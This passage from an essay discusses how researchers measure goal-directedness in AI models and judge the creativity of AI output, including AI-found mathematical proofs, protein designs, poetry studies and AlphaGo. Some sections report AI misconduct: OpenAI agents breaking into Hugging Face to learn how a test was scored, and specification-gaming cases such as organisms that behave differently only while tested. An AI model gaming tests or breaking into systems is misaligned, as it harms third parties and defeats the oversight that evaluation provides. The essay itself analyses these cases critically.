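No model was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time, so long conversations didn't usually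 explain the decline.

The scores also differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were low. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. It is less clear that this is willingness, because the method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it is careless there too, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and score it too high. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Companies may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing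 a different goal effectively.

### Reading a model's map

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for signs of goals inside a language model, Llama 2. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish versions that had learned from a single random word or word fragment in each text from versions that had learned from all of them. The classifier could still tell the two kinds apart when the models had learned from a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera treat the first kind of training as similar to rewarding a system for a few distant results, which they associate with goal-directedness. But the experiment shows only that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, and the link to goals is an assumption.

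Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals in this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then used a classifier to predict each network's task from its connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of connections can serve the same goal. But anyone could have told the networks apart by giving them examples to sort, so the connection strengths did contain the information, and the classifier failed to extract it.

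Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs instead. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. Its share of correct moves fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70% of the squares right, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

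This let Arghal and colleagues check whether a wrong move might have been sensible given a mistaken map of the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Dennett's man under the tree shows why this helps. If we can find out what he believes about the rain without watching what he does, we can learn more from his behaviour about what he wants.

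The evidence has two weaknesses. Often two of the four directions lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would match a blurred map by chance. And altering the internal activity at a single layer of the network didn't change the model's moves. To change them, the experimenters had to alter every layer at once, at particular points in the text. The reconstructed map may therefore not be what guides the model.

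The experimenters also assumed that the model's goal was the square in its instructions, but another of their tests gives a reason to doubt this. They put a key in some mazes that had no door to unlock, and the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. When it made a wrong move in these mazes, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could say that the model slightly wanted the key, or that it wanted only to reach the square and was easily distracted, and these tests don't show which is right.

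### Consistent and scattered mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures whether a model's failures have a consistent direction, without naming a goal behind them. It divides a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes. Suppose a darts player's throws land 3 cm to the left of the target on average, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, of which 16, or 64%, is variance. The paper calls this share incoherence.

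On every task and leading model tested, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently. Many of the agents in the break-in at Hugging Face six months later worked towards the same end, which is a counterexample, but one incident isn't enough to tell which kind of failure is more common.

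Consistency is also an uncertain sign of a goal. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high makes consistent errors but has no goal. Conversely, a system could pursue one unintended goal by whatever means were available and do badly at its assigned task in a different way each time. Its errors would look scattered unless the observer had thought of the goal it was actually pursuing.

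## Judging creativity in the output of AI systems

People who judge an AI system's output usually know what it was asked for, so they don't have to infer a goal from the output alone. This helps more with a request to settle a mathematical conjecture, where it is almost completely clear what would count as success, than with a request for a good poem, where the reader has to decide nearly all of that.

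### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

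*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), explains that nobody has to trust whatever found a proof, because a small program checks it and anyone can write another checker. Mathematicians ran several checkers on Alpöge's proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

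A checker could still accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, a program that redefined "prime" to mean only the number 2 might prove something trivial and label it as a famous result. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that the checks excluded this too, because they confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. The criterion was clearly external, since Riemann stated the problem 167 years before the proof.

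Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers in which an unnamed internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matches with *y* = *x*<sup>3</sup>, a smooth function whose inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously but for which every possible smooth match fails. The Lean proof establishes that such a space exists, but doesn't cover the papers' further argument that there are infinitely many.

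Some such results are short. In July 2026, Alpöge used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another such map can undo it. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes the counterexample as remarkably simple but hidden among an enormous number of possible maps. Readers can check it by multiplying out the polynomials and finding two inputs that give the same output. It fits Yudkowsky's definition of creative surprise very well, because it is an excellent solution that came extremely late in everyone's search ordering.

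### Correct, but is it new?

A correct proof might consist entirely of routine steps. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's proof may not meet that criterion, but Williams writes that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves.

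Zador, who isn't a mathematician, also measures how many fields a proof draws on. A proof scores 4 if its steps are spread evenly over four fields, and 1 if it stays in a single field. This could help identify what Boden calls combinatorial creativity, but a proof might also combine many fields in well-known ways. The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody could try every possible argument of this length, so Claude and Alpöge must have had a good way of deciding what to try.

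An expert can sometimes judge how original an argument is before knowing whether it works. Kim Morrison, who helped to develop one of the methods in OpenAI's papers, recognised that the lead paper follows an existing research programme. The Lean proof takes a different route, so it does not check the lead paper's argument. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the unchecked argument might be "nonsense" and invited people to help write a Lean proof of it.

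Results can also meet a standard that nobody set beforehand. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Two mathematicians compared it with earlier work, and another member of staff and Claude produced a Lean proof. The result could not be judged against the original request, but it could still have turned out to be false or already known.

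### Correct, but is it illuminating?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. People can check an intelligible proof for themselves, learn its ideas and use them elsewhere. Formal proofs seemed to be the ideal because they make every step explicit, but De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may need a different ideal now that AI systems can produce formal proofs in bulk. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made a similar point about the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

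Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof establishes all of them, so "empty" is too strong. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a proof can meet one criterion perfectly and fail another. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof is in the opposite situation. Other mathematicians can read its roughly 900 pages, which he wrote without AI, but in late November they were still working out whether his argument was correct.

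Understanding is also a less definite criterion than correctness. Boston Review lists several recent philosophical accounts of what it means to understand a proof, including reconstructing its underlying plan and having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning. The second is easier to test. If people who have studied a proof can solve related problems that they couldn't solve before, they have probably learned something from it.

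Judging the creativity of an AI system's output can take time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the AI proof of a related result, and one called its implications "staggering". The article also quotes Tao's hope that mathematicians will put more effort into giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". If they find a short, clear proof by simplifying Alpöge's, it will be hard to say how much of its elegance was already in the original.

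### Proteins that stick to their targets

To check a new protein, someone has to make it and see what it does. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed small proteins to bind to five human proteins. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a partner company, Onava, tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. The criterion, binding to the target, is external, since 287 designs failed to meet it.

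The successes were spread unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for the protein IL-17A, and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. Specialised programs supplied the amino-acid sequences for the model's designs and chose which ones to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The 10.9% therefore measures how well GPT-6.2 and these programs worked together, not how often its designs would have succeeded without that selection.

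The same report compares this result with the 19% that the specialised program RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper. This comparison is a reason not to call GPT-6.2 the better designer, but the choice of targets may explain some of the difference.

In a second experiment, the task was to redesign the parts of existing antibodies that bind to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. The rate was probably higher than in the first experiment because the existing antibodies already provided much of the solution. A judge who looked only at success rates would therefore favour the less adventurous work. A design that copied a known protein could also pass the binding test, so judging originality would require comparing each successful design with known proteins.

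Binding is also only an instrumental goal for anyone who wants a medicine. A protein that binds its target might also bind a hundred others, or break down in the body. Each further test adds a criterion, and a design that seems brilliant when judged only on binding may turn out to be useless.

### Bricks, unrelated words and borrowed styles

Stories have no equivalent of the binding test, so researchers who want to compare AI systems with people often use tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the alternative uses test, people list uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas and the kinds of ideas, and assess how rare each idea is among everyone's answers and sometimes how detailed it is. Pearson and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which AI outperformed most people on standard creativity tests.

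Rarity alone is a poor guide, because nonsensical answers, such as using a brick as a pillow for a goldfish, are also rare. Scorers therefore need a criterion for deciding which answers make sense. A newer test, the Divergent Association Task, largely avoids such decisions. People name ten nouns that are as different as possible, and a program uses how the words occur in large collections of text to calculate how far apart their meanings are. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4, since superseded, scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model.

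A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too. The test may still be useful for people, because those who can think of words distant in meaning also tend to do well on other creativity tests. But researchers found that connection in people and can't assume it holds for a language model.

Amabile's consensual assessment is closer to how people ordinarily judge writing. The judges see the pieces in different orders and compare them with one another instead of with an ideal, so each rating depends on the other pieces in the set. If a model writes 50 stories that all end with the same clever twist, the twist may impress a judge who reads one story but will not impress a judge who reads all 50. Anyone comparing a model with human writers therefore has to decide whether to judge single stories or whole collections.

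*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with graduates of creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers chose between two passages at a time without knowing who had written them. The table gives the results for expert readers as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a higher number means they preferred the AI's passages.

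| How the AI was prepared | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Further training on the author's complete works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

Experts compared passages written in the style of a particular author. They strongly preferred the human writers' passages at first, but preferred the AI's after it had trained on the author's books. This is good evidence that a model can write short passages that experts admire, but much weaker evidence of creativity, because the task was to imitate, and a passage in a new style would have done badly.

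### The same poem with a different label

Judges may also rate a work differently depending on who they think made it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested this with poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. They told some readers that a person had written the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing. Readers who thought the poems were by AI rated them lower, whoever had written them.

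Lower ratings for poems labelled as AI-written may reflect prejudice, depending on what the readers were rating. A poem's rhythm doesn't change with its label, so readers who hear a worse rhythm after learning that AI wrote it are making a mistake. But they might reasonably rate the poem as less original if they think a striking phrase is more likely to be borrowed when it comes from a system trained on millions of poems. The admirer of the stones on the beach similarly changed their mind after learning about the waves. Readers who think creativity requires intention have another reason to lower their rating.

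Researchers can separate these explanations by giving readers better evidence, for example by showing that a phrase appears nowhere in the training data. Readers who were worried about borrowing should then raise their originality ratings, while readers who dislike AI poems probably wouldn't.

### Constraints as a criterion

The theory of calibrated surprise is a proposed way to judge writing without a panel. It measures how much the constraints on a passage reduce a reader's uncertainty, in place of popular votes or scoring sheets that divide quality into parts. Its formula has no term for quality, so the theory may seem to have no criterion.

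But somebody has to choose the constraints. Suppose a poet needs one more word and there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, so the reader's uncertainty is 10 bits. If only four of them fit the rhyme, metre and meaning, the uncertainty falls to 2 bits and the score is 8. Now suppose the poet instead requires a word with exactly three vowels, ending in *k*. If four candidates qualify, the score is again 8. Most readers would think the first choice was much harder to make well, because rhyme and meaning matter to them.

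The constraints are therefore a criterion, because they rank words that fit above words that don't. The theory still has some use. It is often easier to agree that a line must suit a character than that the line is good, and the formula shows how demanding several such requirements are together. But it doesn't establish which requirements a good writer should accept.

The theory's proposers tested it on deliberately damaged passages, so they already knew which versions were supposed to be better. To replace a panel, the measure would also have to find good passages that the panel had missed, and someone would then have to decide whether it was right.

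### A move that looked like a mistake

Games provide a firmer criterion, but it may be a long time before anyone can apply it. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played its 37th move where experts would hardly ever play at that stage. A commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's developers later said the program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a human making the move, or about 13 bits of surprise. AlphaGo won the game, and move 37 became the standard example of machine creativity. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be the equivalent in mathematics.

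The 13 bits measure only how unlike human play the move was, and a terrible blunder could score just as high. Viewers who took the move seriously at the time had a better reason to, since AlphaGo had already beaten Lee in the first game. As in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Kasparov, a strange move by a strong player is more likely to be a good one.

The win supported their judgement but didn't prove the move was good, because a strong player can win despite a weak move. Lee won the fourth game after an equally unlikely 78th move, which commentators also celebrated. Later analysis suggested the move would have failed against the best reply. It was still right in one sense, because AlphaGo didn't find that reply.

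A fairer test of a move would be to play on from the same position many times. Suppose a strong program plays 10,000 games after each of two moves, and wins 56% after the unusual move and 53% after the move experts would have chosen. The gap is about four times what chance would usually produce, so the unusual move is probably better, at least when players of that strength continue the game. This test compares the move with an alternative, which the result of a single game can't do.

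### Falling over very fast

Some solutions meet the criterion that somebody wrote down but not the one they had in mind. Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, and many colleagues collected examples from simulated evolution in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one of them, from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move quickly over the ground by rewarding their average speed. Some became tall and rigid, and earned the reward by falling over.

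| What the program produced | Did it meet the written criterion? | Did it do what people wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| A tall creature that falls over | Yes, it moves fast | No, it can't travel |
| A sorting program that always returns an empty list | Yes, nothing is out of order | No, it loses the data |
| Digital organisms that stop reproducing only while the experimenter tests them | Yes, they pass as slow reproducers | No, they reproduce quickly afterwards |
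| A six-legged robot that walks on its elbows | Yes, its feet never touch the ground | Yes, it found a gait that seemed impossible |

Each of these is a creative surprise by the written criterion, because it ranks high and the experimenters would have been slow to think of it. But Yudkowsky's definition uses the observer's own preferences, and Sims didn't want creatures that fell over. Someone who admires the falling creature is treating the written rule as a puzzle, as people do when they admire a lawyer for finding a loophole in a contract they would never have signed. They can consistently call the creature an ingenious way to satisfy the rule and still think it useless for solving the problem.

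When an experimenter rejects a successful result by saying "That isn't what I meant", the real criterion usually existed before the result. The rejection may look suspicious because the boy in the forest also chose his target after seeing where the arrow landed. But if someone had asked the experimenter in advance whether a sorting program could throw away the list, the answer would have been no. It is less clear what the robot's designers would have said about elbows, and in such cases people may only discover what they want after seeing the result.

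In a more serious recent example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored. A security researcher might find their methods ingenious, but the break-in was no use to anyone who wanted the test to measure the agents' abilities, and it harmed a company that had no part in setting the test. A harmful thing can still be creative, as a torture device can be, so praising the agents' ingenuity doesn't require overlooking the harm.

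### When the judge can't follow

All these judgements become harder when the judge can't understand the output. A person who can't follow an argument often can't tell whether it is profound or meaningless. Porter and Machery suspected that something like this had affected their readers, who tended to prefer the AI poems and to mistake the complexity of the human ones for machine-generated incoherence. Experts have the same difficulty with mathematics. In Quanta Magazine, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called a nearly 100-page paper that Alpöge wrote with Claude "so poorly written".

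A checker helps because the judge doesn't need to understand the argument. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's incomprehensible proofs is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. The odds are 999 to 1 against a given proof before the check, and about 1,000 to 1 in favour if the checker accepts it. A second checker improves the odds further only if it doesn't share the first one's faults, so it mattered that mathematicians used several different programs on the Riemann proof.

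The judge still has to understand what the proof establishes, but this is usually far easier than understanding the proof itself. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, can be stated in a few lines, while its proof takes millions. A proof's length also doesn't show that it is deep. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. According to Landymore, Alpöge had made the proof long on purpose and expected most of it to be unnecessary.

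When no checker exists, a judge can look for consequences that are easier to assess than the work itself. A biologist who couldn't follow Mendel's reasoning could still have grown peas to test his predictions. If an AI system produces a new method that the judge doesn't understand, the judge can ask it to use the method on a small problem with a known answer. A wrong answer would show that the method doesn't always work, though a few correct answers wouldn't prove it reliable.

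Unlike a scientific theory, a baffling poem makes no predictions to test, but a judge can still test whether other people have found something in it. Suppose ten readers have seen all but one line of the poem and say they understand it. The judge mixes the missing line with nine plausible substitutes and asks each reader, separately, to pick the original. If the readers were guessing, one in ten would succeed on average. If eight succeed, the poem almost certainly follows some standard that the readers have learned and that the substitutes fail to meet. The judge would then have a reason to keep reading, though the standard might turn out to be dull.
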